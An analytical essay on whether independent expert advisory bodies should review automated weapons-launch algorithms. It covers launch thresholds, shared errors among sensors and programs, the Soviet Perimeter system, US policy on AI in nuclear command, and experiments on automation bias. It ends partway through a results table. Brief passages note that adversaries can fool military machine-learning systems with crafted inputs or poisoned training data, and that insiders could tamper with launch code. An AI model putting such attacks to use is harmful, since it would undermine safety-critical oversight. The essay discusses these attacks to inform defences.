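# Expert advisory bodies and the development of automated weapons-launch algorithms

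## What a launch algorithm does and who builds it

A launch algorithm is software that uses sensor data to determine whether to fire a weapon. Some launch algorithms fire the weapon themselves, while others make a recommendation to a person, who has seconds or minutes to accept it. Warships and air-defence batteries have used such software for decades, because an anti-ship missile can cross the last few miles before a crew has time to discuss a response. Missile defence also relies on it. In nuclear forces, software helps detect attacks and transmit orders, but in the United States only the president can order a nuclear launch.

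Under single-actor control, one office, company or person sets the rules that the launch software follows, tests them and accepts the result, with no independent check. One alternative is to add an advisory body, a group of experts that examines the software and makes recommendations but does not approve or command. How much such a group could contribute depends on which parts of the software involve important judgements and who makes those judgements now.

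### The chain from sensor to shot

On a warship under attack, radar first detects an object. Software then classifies it as an airliner, friendly aircraft or type of missile by comparing its speed, height, course and radio replies with those typical of each. Next, the software estimates where the object is heading, how soon it will arrive and how likely it is to be hostile. It compares this threat estimate with the launch threshold, the probability of attack above which it fires or recommends firing. Authorisation comes either from a person pressing a button or from the crew having already switched on an automatic mode. The weapon then fires.

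The nuclear chain has the same steps but involves many more people. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment that carry out these steps. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of the American system, takes five functions from the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy: detecting and characterising an attack, adapting plans, connecting the president with advisers, receiving and executing the president's orders, and managing the forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites estimates that the American system includes some 250 separate ground, air and space systems. Infrared satellites and ground radars supply the warning, and another system merges their data into an assessment for the president and military leaders.

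| Step | Ship's or battery's air defence | Missile defence | US nuclear command and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software, from radar | Software, from satellites and radar | Software, from satellites and radar |
| Classification | Software; the crew can correct it | Software, which must tell warheads from debris and decoys | Software and warning officers |
| Estimate of the threat | Software ranks the targets | Software predicts the point of impact | Software and warning officers |
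| Comparison with a threshold | Software, with settings the crew chose | Software, with settings the crew chose | Human judgement; no public numerical threshold |
| Authorisation | Crew, case by case or in advance | Crew, case by case; in advance on some batteries | The president alone |
| Firing | Software | Software, after release | Crews, on a verified order |

Machines therefore already do much of the work in the nuclear column. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green note in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that many countries have automated parts of early warning, command and control, and missile targeting. Most of this software is an older kind, for which programmers write if-then rules by hand. It works well in predictable settings but often badly in new ones, because it can only follow those rules.

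### What the threshold contains

The threshold looks like a technical setting, but elementary decision theory shows how much else goes into it. Let *M* be the extra harm from holding fire when the attack is real, and *F* the harm from firing when there is no attack. If the software puts the probability of attack at *p*, firing carries the lower expected harm when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when

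*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

For a ship facing a missile, *M* may be the loss of the ship and its crew, while *F* is usually the price of an interceptor, so a low threshold makes sense unless the object might be an airliner. For nuclear forces, *F* is a nuclear war started by mistake. *M* is harder to determine. Firing back does not stop the incoming missiles, so the loss from waiting consists mainly of the weapons and commanders that the missiles would destroy. A country whose submarines could retaliate afterwards loses comparatively little by waiting, so its threshold should be close to certainty. A country that fears losing everything in the first strike faces a larger *M* and has reason to accept a lower threshold. Horowitz and his co-authors similarly conclude, without using algebra, that the states most worried about their ability to retaliate will find risky automation most attractive.

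Sensors cannot supply *F* or *M*. The result also depends on the probability of attack before any alarm has sounded, which sensors cannot supply either. In an invented example, a real attack has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on any given day, and a sensor never misses one but produces a false alarm (a report of an attack that is not happening) on one day in a thousand. An alarm from that sensor then has about a 0.1 per cent probability of being real. If a second sensor with the same record, whose errors are independent of the first's, also raises an alarm, the probability rises to about 50 per cent. If an analyst in a crisis instead sets the starting probability at one in ten thousand, the same two alarms give 99 per cent. With a threshold of, say, 90 per cent, identical sensor data would therefore produce opposite results.

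The second sensor helps only if its faults are independent of the first's. If both sensors pass their data through one faulty program, the second alarm adds nothing and the original figure stays near 0.1 per cent. A mistake that several sensors, programs or reviewers make together because of a common source is called a shared error. The American nuclear warning system has a safeguard against shared errors in its sensors. The Congressional Research Service describes a rule of "dual phenomenology", which requires two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as radar and infrared. The rule does not by itself protect against an error in software that later processes the data from both sources.

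### Degrees of automation

Officers and engineers usually classify these systems by how much control a person keeps. A system with a human "in the loop" fires only after a person approves. One with a human "on the loop" fires unless a person stops it, which Horowitz and colleagues call supervised autonomy. They call a system fully autonomous when it operates for a time without supervision.

Existing air defences can operate with different degrees of human control. The Phalanx gun on American warships can search for, track and shoot at a missile by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. Patriot, an American ground-based system against aircraft and ballistic missiles, has a semi-automatic mode, in which the operator must approve each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the operator can only veto it. A 2026 US Senate bill, published on GovInfo, counts operator-supervised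 systems as autonomous weapons because they too can select and engage targets without further input. That seems the safer definition when the operator has only a few seconds to veto. Even an operator who must approve each engagement may show what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

### Perimeter and a proposed American counterpart

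The best-known attempt to automate nuclear retaliation is the Soviet system Perimeter, which Western writers call "Dead Hand". It entered service in January 1985, in case a strike killed the leaders before they could give an order. Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, described it as a series of conditions. A high official had to switch it on in a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it found signs of one, it checked the communication links to the General Staff. If the links still worked and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, it shut itself down. If the links had failed, it transferred launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker. Small command rockets could then fly across the country and broadcast the launch order to the remaining missiles.

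Sources disagree about whether those duty officers made the final decision. Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said in 1992 that the system would launch all missiles automatically. Viktor Surikov, who had helped to run a leading missile research institute, said a year later that engineers had designed an automatic version but that Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Another Soviet official, Vitaly Katayev, remembered a working system that was not completely automatic. More recent accounts favour the human version. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), for example, describes three officers in a bunker who were to launch the command rockets. Moscow has not published the design, so the question rests on interviews. Even if the officers did make the decision, they would have been cut off from their superiors, with little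 except the system's own report to check it against.

Yarynich also argued that Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader with an unconfirmed warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true. The argument has some force, because Perimeter's launch conditions require explosions on Soviet territory, which radar reflections or a satellite fault cannot produce. However, it depends on the leader trusting the system enough to wait.

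In 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, published "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'". Field reports that they argued hypersonic and stealthy missiles had left American leaders too little time to respond. They proposed a system based on artificial intelligence, with responses fixed in advance, that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces". They also listed alternatives, including stronger second-strike forces and a readiness to attack first on warning, but Field judges that they preferred the automated system.

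The proposed American system resembles Perimeter less than the title suggests. It would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat and would not necessarily wait for a detonation. Lowther and McGiffin would have automated the estimate, the threshold and the authorisation together, and removed the one condition that makes Perimeter hard to trigger by a false alarm. The political scientist Michael Horowitz further objected, in comments to Field, that no country has fought a nuclear missile war, so the developers would have to train the algorithm on simulated attacks alone. He also thought a secure second strike made such speed unnecessary. Lowther and McGiffin's reply to that last point was that a country launches a second strike only after a first strike has hit. This is a fair reply about deterrence, but it does not address the lack of data.

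### Where the design choices lie

Most of the choices that determine how a launch algorithm behaves are made long before any alarm. The programme office, the part of a defence ministry that buys the system, makes the first ones when it sets requirements for what the software must recognise, how fast it must respond and how many threats it may miss. If the office demands a very low rate of misses and says little about false alarms, it has in effect lowered the threshold before coding starts.

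The contractor turns the requirements into a program and settles many questions they leave open, such as how to treat a sensor that drops out or what the screen shows first. If the system learns from examples, the contractor usually assembles those too. Horowitz and colleagues warned that an adversary can fool such systems with specially constructed inputs or by corrupting their training data, and concluded in 2019 that the technique was not mature enough for nuclear operations without human control. Artificial intelligence has advanced a great deal since then. But real examples of nuclear attack remain scarce, so whoever writes the simulation still decides which patterns the algorithm learns to classify as an attack.

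Testers choose the scenarios that the system must pass. If they use the contractor's simulation, the test may repeat the contractor's assumptions. Lawyers ask whether the armed forces can use the weapon within the law of armed conflict, and they depend on the testers for the facts. Commanders make the last choices, often on the day of use, about which mode to switch on, in which area, and at what setting.

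The software also has a fallback rule for when communications fail. It can hold fire, continue under its last instructions or pass authority to somebody lower in the chain of command, as Perimeter reportedly did. Hays describes two conflicting demands, that nuclear weapons must always be usable when the president orders it and never otherwise. A fallback that better meets the first demand tends to meet the second less well, and engineers cannot determine the right balance by technical means.

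The American system has no single, all-powerful designer. The commander of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, formally leads the whole enterprise, but Hays complains that too many responsibilities are still divided among other organisations. This division does not in itself create an independent check, because each office may control, test and accept its own component while nobody outside examines how the components behave together.

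### Commitments to human control of nuclear use

The current US rule on artificial intelligence and nuclear launch is in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, the annual law in which Congress sets policy for the Pentagon (full text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). The first part of the section supports the use of AI in early warning, communications and planning, and urges particular care. The second part makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether through the functioning of weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, or the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

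This is a statement of policy, not a prohibition. Congress wrote "should", attached no penalty and required no report. The section protects human action in carrying out the president's decision, but it does not require a person to check the estimate on which the president decides. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the provision, claims that it keeps final authorisation "firmly under human control", which describes the provision's aim better than its wording.

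Executive policy goes further, though a president can change it without Congress. In the 2022 nuclear review, the administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, which covers the warning of an attack as well as the order to launch. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, repeated the commitment to the Senate in 2025, but he also said the command would use AI to speed up human decisions.

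Congress does not appear to have changed section 1638 since. *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, from the Federation of American Scientists, includes no AI provision in its overview of the next year's act. A list of that act's notable AI provisions by LawAI, a legal research group, includes none on nuclear use. Both are selective, so they could omit a minor amendment.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stricter rule in its draft act for fiscal year 2027. The draft would forbid using AI or autonomous technology for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) gives a similar account. In the previous Congress, the bill described in AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch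 by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* would have denied federal money for a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, the 2026 draft would not ban AI from nuclear targeting. It also appears to allow software that recommends a launch to a president who then decides.

The draft is not law. A motion to take it up in the Senate failed on 14 July 2026, with 50 votes for and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* attributes the failure to Democratic protest over the war with Iran, not to its AI provisions, and adds that the House narrowly passed its own version that month. As of mid-November, the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a common text, according to Legal 500's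 *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

In November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is a political commitment that does not define human control or set up a means of verifying it. Like the American statute, it concerns the decision to use the weapons and does not mention the software that may shape that decision.

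### Advising, reviewing, approving and commanding

An advisory body can tell a programme office that its threshold is too low, but it cannot change the threshold. Internal review looks similar from the outside, but the reviewers are officials of the ministry building the weapon. The approving authority is the official with the legal power to authorise or refuse development or fielding. Commanders then use the weapon within the limits of that approval.

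A group's title does not always show what power it holds. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress established a Council on Oversight for the national leadership's command and communications system in the act for fiscal year 2014. The council's members are senior defence officials, so it belongs with internal review. One provision of the 2026 draft, as summarised by the Senate Armed Services Committee, would put into statute the Pentagon's own review process for autonomous weapons, which now rests on a departmental directive. Another would do the same for a Science, Technology, and Innovation Advisory Board, whose role is to advise. The draft would also have the Pentagon's operational test office check that these weapons work in realistic conditions, although the Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

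The draft would also require the weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. Without these records, outside advisers can examine a specification but not what the software did.

There is no time to convene a panel after an alarm, so experts can influence a launch only beforehand, through the requirements, the data, the threshold and the fallback. A ministry can give them access while those choices are still open by setting a hold point, a stage of development that the project may not pass until a named review is complete. It can also give the official they advise a duty to respond, either by accepting a recommendation or by giving written reasons for refusing it. Without either measure, a programme office can consult experts and still make every decision alone.

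## Theory: the arguments for and against one actor writing the algorithm

The arguments for letting a programme office write, test and accept its own launch algorithm are that it knows the system better than any outsider, it can keep the design secret, and everyone knows who is responsible when something goes wrong. The five arguments against this arrangement concern values, shared errors, power, self-interest and the range of knowledge the work requires. They differ in strength, and some support better staffing or testing as much as they support an outside advisory body.

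### Who decides how bad a mistake is

The launch threshold, *p*\* = *F* / (*F* + *M*), depends only on the ratio of *F*, the harm of a false launch, to *M*, the harm of a missed attack. If a false launch is 9 times as bad as a missed attack, the threshold is 90 per cent. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 99.9 per cent.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack on each day of a long crisis is 1 in 10,000, and that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the days without one. Ten million such days would contain about 1,000 attacks. The sensor would report about 990 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms, so a single report has about a 9 per cent chance of being real. Two sensors with independent errors would both report on about 980 of the days with an attack and about 10 of the days without one, so a double report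 has about a 99 per cent chance of being real. If the two sensors share all their errors, the chance stays at about 9 per cent.

| Evidence | Probability of attack | *F*/*M* = 9 (threshold 90%) | *F*/*M* = 999 (threshold 99.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 9% | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| Two independent reports | 99% | Launch | Hold fire |
| Two reports with fully shared errors | 9% | Hold fire | Hold fire |

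Two people can agree on all the data and arithmetic in the middle row and still reach opposite decisions. A third independent report would raise the probability to about 99.999 per cent, which is enough for both. Because their values differ, they would require different amounts of evidence before the algorithm fires.

Some people would reject the formula itself because it puts both harms on one scale and counts only expected harm. They might hold that a state must never risk killing millions by mistake, whatever the odds. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article on the costs and benefits of AI in nuclear forces, argues that wisdom, compassion and mercy have a role in these decisions, and that people with no genuine fear of nuclear war are probably the wrong ones to make them. If so, the person who sets the threshold needs those qualities as much as the person who orders the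 launch.

This does not mean that experts should choose the threshold. A contractor can reply that the minister should decide how bad a false launch is relative to a missed attack, and engineers should implement that ratio. A radar physicist on an advisory body has no better claim than the contractor to say how bad a missed attack would be. But a specification may never state the ratio. Advisers can work it out from the settings, since firing at a 90 per cent probability of attack implies that a false launch is nine times as bad as a missed attack. They can then ask the approving authority whether he or she agrees.

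### Errors that designers and reviewers share

Even a small overlap in the two sensors' errors undoes much of the rise from 9 to 99 per cent. Suppose the second sensor repeats one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms. A double report then has only about a 50 per cent chance of being real. An algorithm written on the assumption that the sensors are independent would still calculate 99 per cent and, with a threshold of 90 per cent, would launch. A false double report would occur about once in 27 years, compared with about once in 2,700 years if the sensors were independent.

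An American false alarm in November 1979 had a common source of this kind. Somebody loaded a training tape into an operational warning computer, and a realistic training tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* concludes that an AI system combining those data would almost certainly have reported a real attack. Somebody had to look beyond the sensor data to recognise the mistake.

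Separately written programs can also share errors, and the classic experiment on this used a launch algorithm. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program from one specification. Each version checked simulated radar reflections against a set of conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. In 1984 the researchers ran all 27 on a million test cases and compared the results with a trusted reference version.

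Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases. But several programs failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight of the 27 failed. Most of the students had only a few months of work experience, and any discrepancy among 241 outputs counted as a failure, even if the launch decision was correct. Advocates of using several versions replied that better development practice could keep the versions from failing on the same cases. Knight and Leveson's explanation was that people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work separately. When they asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

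Probability theory shows why separation is not enough. Let *θ* be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer gets a particular case wrong. The chance that two programmers both get it wrong is *θ*², and the average of *θ*² over all cases equals the square of the average *θ* plus the variance of *θ*. Multiplying the two average failure rates therefore gives the right answer only when the variance is zero, meaning every case is equally hard.

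The same reasoning applies to people who review software. Suppose reviewers miss 10 per cent of flaws on average. If all flaws are equally hard to see, two reviewers working separately will both miss only 1 per cent. But if reviewers with the same training all miss the same 10 per cent, adding a second reviewer, or even twenty, will not help. Officials who review software internally using the contractor's simulation may all miss the same flaws in this way, however honest and careful they are.

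More recent work has not restored the assumption that versions fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the launch-interceptor experiment with AI coding agents, in 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and reports that groups of versions are more reliable on average than single programs. This result is compatible with shared errors, because a majority vote can help even when some failures overlap. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli at NASA concluded that experiments cannot justify the assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

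Lowther and McGiffin returned to the American "dead hand" proposal five years later, in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, and added a safeguard. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree on each assessment before the system passed it on, and any disagreement would bring in a human. They compared the algorithms to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. Requiring agreement would probably reduce false alarms, but Knight and Leveson's results suggest that different algorithms sometimes fail together, and that how often they do so cannot be calculated by multiplying their failure rates.

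An advisory body can have the same weakness. If its members are retired officers and former contractors who learned from the same simulations, they may approve the same mistakes and make them look more credible. The remedy is to choose people with different training and let them work from raw sensor data instead of the programme office's summary. Knight and Leveson studied programs, so applying their result to panels is an inference, but their proposed explanation concerns how people solve problems.

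### Control of the code and control of the weapon

Launching traditional nuclear weapons requires many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or hesitate. Automation can reduce the number of people needed. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a government might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted agents could control them, and that this would appeal especially to a regime that feared a coup by its military elite. In such a system, anyone who can change the launch rules holds part of the power to launch.

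Whoever writes the software can shape a launch decision even where a president keeps the formal authority to make it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes an automated chain that begins with satellite and radar data and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. A human is technically in the loop, but the leader has no other information to base a decision on, and automation bias makes it even harder to reject the recommendation.

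The first use of nuclear weapons provides a partial analogy. General Leslie Groves directed the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. According to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons*, Groves also drafted the order to use it. The Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff approved the order, and the surviving documents strongly suggest that President Truman did not start that process. Knight-Boyle points out that Truman could still have stopped the bombing. Groves therefore did not have the final decision, but he influenced it far more than his formal position would suggest.

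Having one actor write the algorithm also creates a security risk. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, note that a rule requiring two people to arm a nuclear weapon forces an attacker to compromise two insiders instead of one. Source code deserves the same precaution, because if one office writes, tests and accepts it, a single disloyal or deceived employee may be enough to compromise it. Such interference is harder to find in machine learning systems, because reviewers cannot scrutinise many learned behaviours as closely as hand-written rules (Avin and Amadae, 2019).

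A defender of single-actor control can answer that programmers do not choose when the weapon is used or against whom, and that commanders can switch the system off. This is a good answer for a ship's gun, because the crew decides when to enable the automatic mode and can see at least some of the surroundings. It is much weaker for a nuclear system in automatic mode. Even there, advisers cannot take power away from whoever controls the code. They can only show where that power lies, and their work is of little use if whoever controls the code changes it after they have read it.

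### The builders' interest in fielding

People who have spent years on a weapon usually want it to enter service. Groves's first briefing paper for Truman, in April 1945, shows how this can affect the advice a leader receives. Groves opened by presenting the bomb as a likely decisive factor in winning the war and saving American lives, and later wrote that Japan had always been the expected target and that a specially trained air group was about to leave for its overseas base. Knight-Boyle observes that the paper did not suggest Truman could choose otherwise. This is a single case from a world war and concerns a bomb rather than an algorithm, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

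Some writers on military AI, reasoning from incentives, expect similar pressures today. Avin and Amadae warn that the promise of new capabilities may lead armed forces to deploy insecure systems. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that policymakers who do not understand the technology may overestimate its importance for fear of investing too little. Horowitz and colleagues, by contrast, thought risk-averse bureaucracies were unlikely to be among the first to adopt machine learning for nuclear operations.

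Both predictions could be right about different offices, but managers do seem to face the consequences of delay sooner than those of a rare flaw. A late project embarrasses them within months, whereas a flaw that produces one false alarm in 20 years will probably appear after they have moved to other jobs. That is a good reason to have somebody whose career does not depend on the project check it. This could be an outside expert, but a well-protected government test office would also do.

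### Knowledge that no single profession has

Anticipating how a launch algorithm can fail takes knowledge from several professions. A radar engineer may know that certain weather produces false tracks, but not how the program handles two tracks that merge. The programmer who knows that may not know how a tired operator will interpret the resulting display. A lawyer has to judge whether the system can distinguish civilian aircraft from targets well enough, and a strategist has to consider how an enemy will react to learning that the system is on.

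Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a vehicle-recognition model that was trained on forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. An infantry officer might not expect this, because a truck looks much the same to a person in either place. A machine-learning specialist would expect it but might not know that the army planned to use the system in a desert. The paper also reports that armed forces around the world have said they lack the AI expertise to keep their doctrine and rules up to date. Its argument calls for some caution because its authors include AI researchers who are arguing for a larger role for AI researchers, although one author works at the US Army War College.

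Lowther and McGiffin, who advocate automation, make the same point in their second War on the Rocks article. They write that algorithms are only as good as their designers, and that a team of programmers, data scientists and mathematicians will build a "deeply flawed and biased model" if it leaves out social scientists, military operators and others. As advocates, they have an incentive to make the engineering sound easy, so this concession carries some weight.

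However, a programme office could hire all these people itself, so the argument from knowledge supports a mixed team but gives no reason to make it independent. It supports an outside body only when combined with the points about shared errors and self-interest. A psychologist on the contractor's payroll has the right training, but gets the same briefings as the engineers and has the same reasons to want the system finished.

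### Secrecy, delay and responsibility

A launch threshold is worth keeping secret because an enemy who knew it could design an attack to stay just below it, or imitate the signals that would trigger a launch. Outside advisers increase the number of people a foreign intelligence service can bribe, hack or deceive. Avin and Amadae list civilian contractors among the people through whom an attacker might reach nuclear systems, and advisers with access to the design would belong on that list.

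Governments can reduce this risk by giving advisers security clearances and showing each one only what they need. But most people who already hold the right clearances have worked in defence, so secrecy tends to fill the body with those most likely to share the builders' assumptions. In *NC3 Decision Making*, an essay on who should have the power to order nuclear use, the historian Wellerstein (2019) says that confining that debate to classified circles has traditionally limited the range of ideas people consider. The best compromise is probably to discuss methods in public and numbers in secret. Outsiders can criticise the formula for a threshold, or the way a test handles shared errors, without knowing any country's settings.

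The objection about delay is weaker here than in the debate about presidential authority. Wellerstein takes seriously the argument that a country under attack may have only minutes, which favours one decision-maker over a committee. But advisers would review a launch algorithm during its development, when a month or two is normally available.

Delay can still lead to deaths. If a ship needs a software update to recognise a new missile that is already sinking other ships, each week of review leaves it exposed. A review is worth the delay when the expected harm it prevents exceeds the expected harm from waiting. The expected harm it prevents is the chance that it finds and fixes a serious flaw, multiplied by the damage that flaw would do. For an urgent change to a ship's defences, it may be better to field the update first and review it soon afterwards. If a country's submarines can retaliate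 anyway, delaying its nuclear launch software by a few months sacrifices little benefit, while a flaw could do enormous damage, so a long review is easy to justify.

Wellerstein compares proposals to require additional consent for nuclear use, from a veto for one cabinet member to a full vote of Congress. He writes that small groups may be more effective but are more prone to groupthink, in which members suppress their doubts to stay in agreement. In large groups, each member may leave the responsibility to the others. An advisory body could have either problem. A minister could also approve a bad system and later shift responsibility to the experts by saying that they had raised no objection.

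The usual reply, which is correct in law, is that advisers only advise, so the approving authority remains as responsible as before. But people do hide behind advice. Requiring the authority to respond to advice in writing helps, because it attaches one official's name and reasons to each refusal. Responsibility can also be unclear when a single actor controls the algorithm. An official who never had to examine the threshold can blame the contractor, the contractor can blame the requirements, and the operator can blame the machine.

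### Automation as a deterrent

One serious argument for automating nuclear retaliation is that it would make war less likely. An enemy might attack in the hope that its missiles would arrive before the president could respond. Lowther and McGiffin called any reduction in decision and response time "inherently dangerous and destabilizing" in their original article, which Air University republished as *America Needs a Dead Hand*. If retaliation became certain, an enemy could no longer hope to escape it.

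In the later version of the proposal, the president would go through a comprehensive set of attack scenarios with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would detect an attack and remind the president of the response chosen for the nearest scenario. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. Lowther and McGiffin say that a president now has less than ten minutes to decide and does not take part in nuclear exercises, so a calm decision made in advance might well be better. But somebody would have to write the rule for which scenario is "nearest" to an attack that nobody foresaw, and in automatic mode that rule could determine the response. *When the World's at Stake*, a reply to the 2019 article published in War on the Rocks, calls autonomous nuclear command "a recipe for disaster" and says its supporters expect too much from future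 automation.

A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out could be suicidal. In theory, a leader can make the threat more believable by handing the decision to a machine, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this idea in an experiment with British participants. They read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO responded with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Putin kept the decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if it detected the NATO action.

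Among 800 members of the public, automation raised the estimated chance of Russian nuclear use by about 12 percentage points. Twenty per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 per cent for the non-automated one. With milder wording and about 1,060 new participants, automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant. In contrast, 117 Members of Parliament thought nuclear use about equally likely in both versions, at 39 per cent, but were about 9 percentage points less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates when a machine was in charge.

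These results give the deterrence argument limited support. But they concern an aggressor trying to keep others from helping its victim, while Lowther and McGiffin want to deter a first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz say their findings do not mean that states should adopt such systems.

Even if automation deters, that is not a reason for one actor to write the software. The threat depends on nobody intervening after activation, and advisers work before then. They could make the system less likely to respond to a false alarm without making it less likely to respond to a real attack. Deterrence and safety conflict, however, if fear of an accident is part of what deters. In the first experiment, automation also raised the estimated chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 points, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that this fear may itself encourage the other side to back down. A government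 that wanted this effect would have a reason to keep its system looking dangerous, and probably to keep independent experts away from it.

### Prohibition instead of advice

Supporters of a ban can object that expert advice makes the systems they want banned look respectable. Once a panel has helped to set a threshold, the government can say that independent experts have examined the weapon, even if it ignored most of their advice. A panel that is allowed to discuss only how to build an algorithm also accepts, by taking part, that somebody should build it.

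The case for prohibition is strongest for software that could launch nuclear weapons by itself. As *F* grows in relation to *M*, the threshold approaches 100 per cent. A person who believes that no machine should ever start a nuclear war has in effect set the threshold at exactly 100 per cent, which no sensor evidence can meet, and has no use for advice on improving the algorithm. A ban also means that advisers do not have to judge whether the system's failure rate is low enough, which testing cannot establish if Butler and Finelli are right.

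Simmons-Edler and colleagues prefer regulation based on how systems behave. They say humanitarian campaigns for bans or strict human control raise valid concerns but are too detached from the technology to deal with problems such as poor performance in unfamiliar surroundings. Weapons that can switch between human approval and automatic attack also make it hard to say what a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons would cover. Their proposed rule would require extra oversight wherever machine learning is necessary to the system and contributes to a decision about lethal force, even if it only advises. They also consider recruiting civilian researchers into military programmes a danger in itself, and an advisory body could contribute to this recruitment.

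An international ban would be hard to verify. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that satellites can observe missile silos but not software, and that a state could easily disguise a program's purpose from inspectors. This is a strong objection to relying on a treaty. It is a weaker objection to a country banning its own automatic nuclear launch systems, as the Senate committee's 2026 draft would do, because a country with secure retaliatory forces gives up little even if its rivals cheat.

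A ban on automatic nuclear launch would still leave much launch software in use. Programs would continue to assess warnings and might recommend a response to the president. Warships would still need automatic defences, and banning these would expose sailors to attack and reduce the risk of catastrophe much less than the nuclear ban would. It therefore seems reasonable to prohibit automatic nuclear launch and seek advice on the rest. The worry about legitimacy would remain, and advisers could answer it only if they were free to recommend that a particular system should not exist.

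## Experiments on people who rely on automated military advice

If an operator approves whatever the software recommends, the people who chose its data, threshold and display have in effect already decided when to fire. A check at the moment of launch would add almost nothing, and only a review during development could catch a mistake in time. Early review matters less if operators usually notice bad advice, but it still has value. If a flawed system recommends ten wrong launches over its lifetime and operators reject nine, one still happens. A review that removed half of the wrong recommendations would halve the expected number of wrong launches if operators rejected the rest at the same rate. They might reject a smaller share, though, because reviewers may find mainly the obvious flaws, which operators would have noticed anyway.

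### Cadets, civilians and enemy aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets were taking a compulsory course in international relations, and a little under half of those invited completed the survey. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

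Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. They checked the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They completed five practice rounds, then ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. Each participant gave a first answer, then received a suggestion from a supposed team member and could keep or change the answer.

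The researchers randomly varied three things: whether the suggestion came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that source had "undergone extensive testing" or was still in testing, and whether the suggestion was right. This produced eight conditions, and a ninth had no suggestion.

Kahn and her co-authors counted a switch to the algorithm's wrong answer as automation bias. They counted a failure to follow correct AI advice as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. The main comparison covers only the five easier rounds, because in the harder ones the researchers hid one feature completely, so participants could not check the advice by eye.

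| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of wrong-advice trials, adjusted for background | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as algorithm aversion, share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

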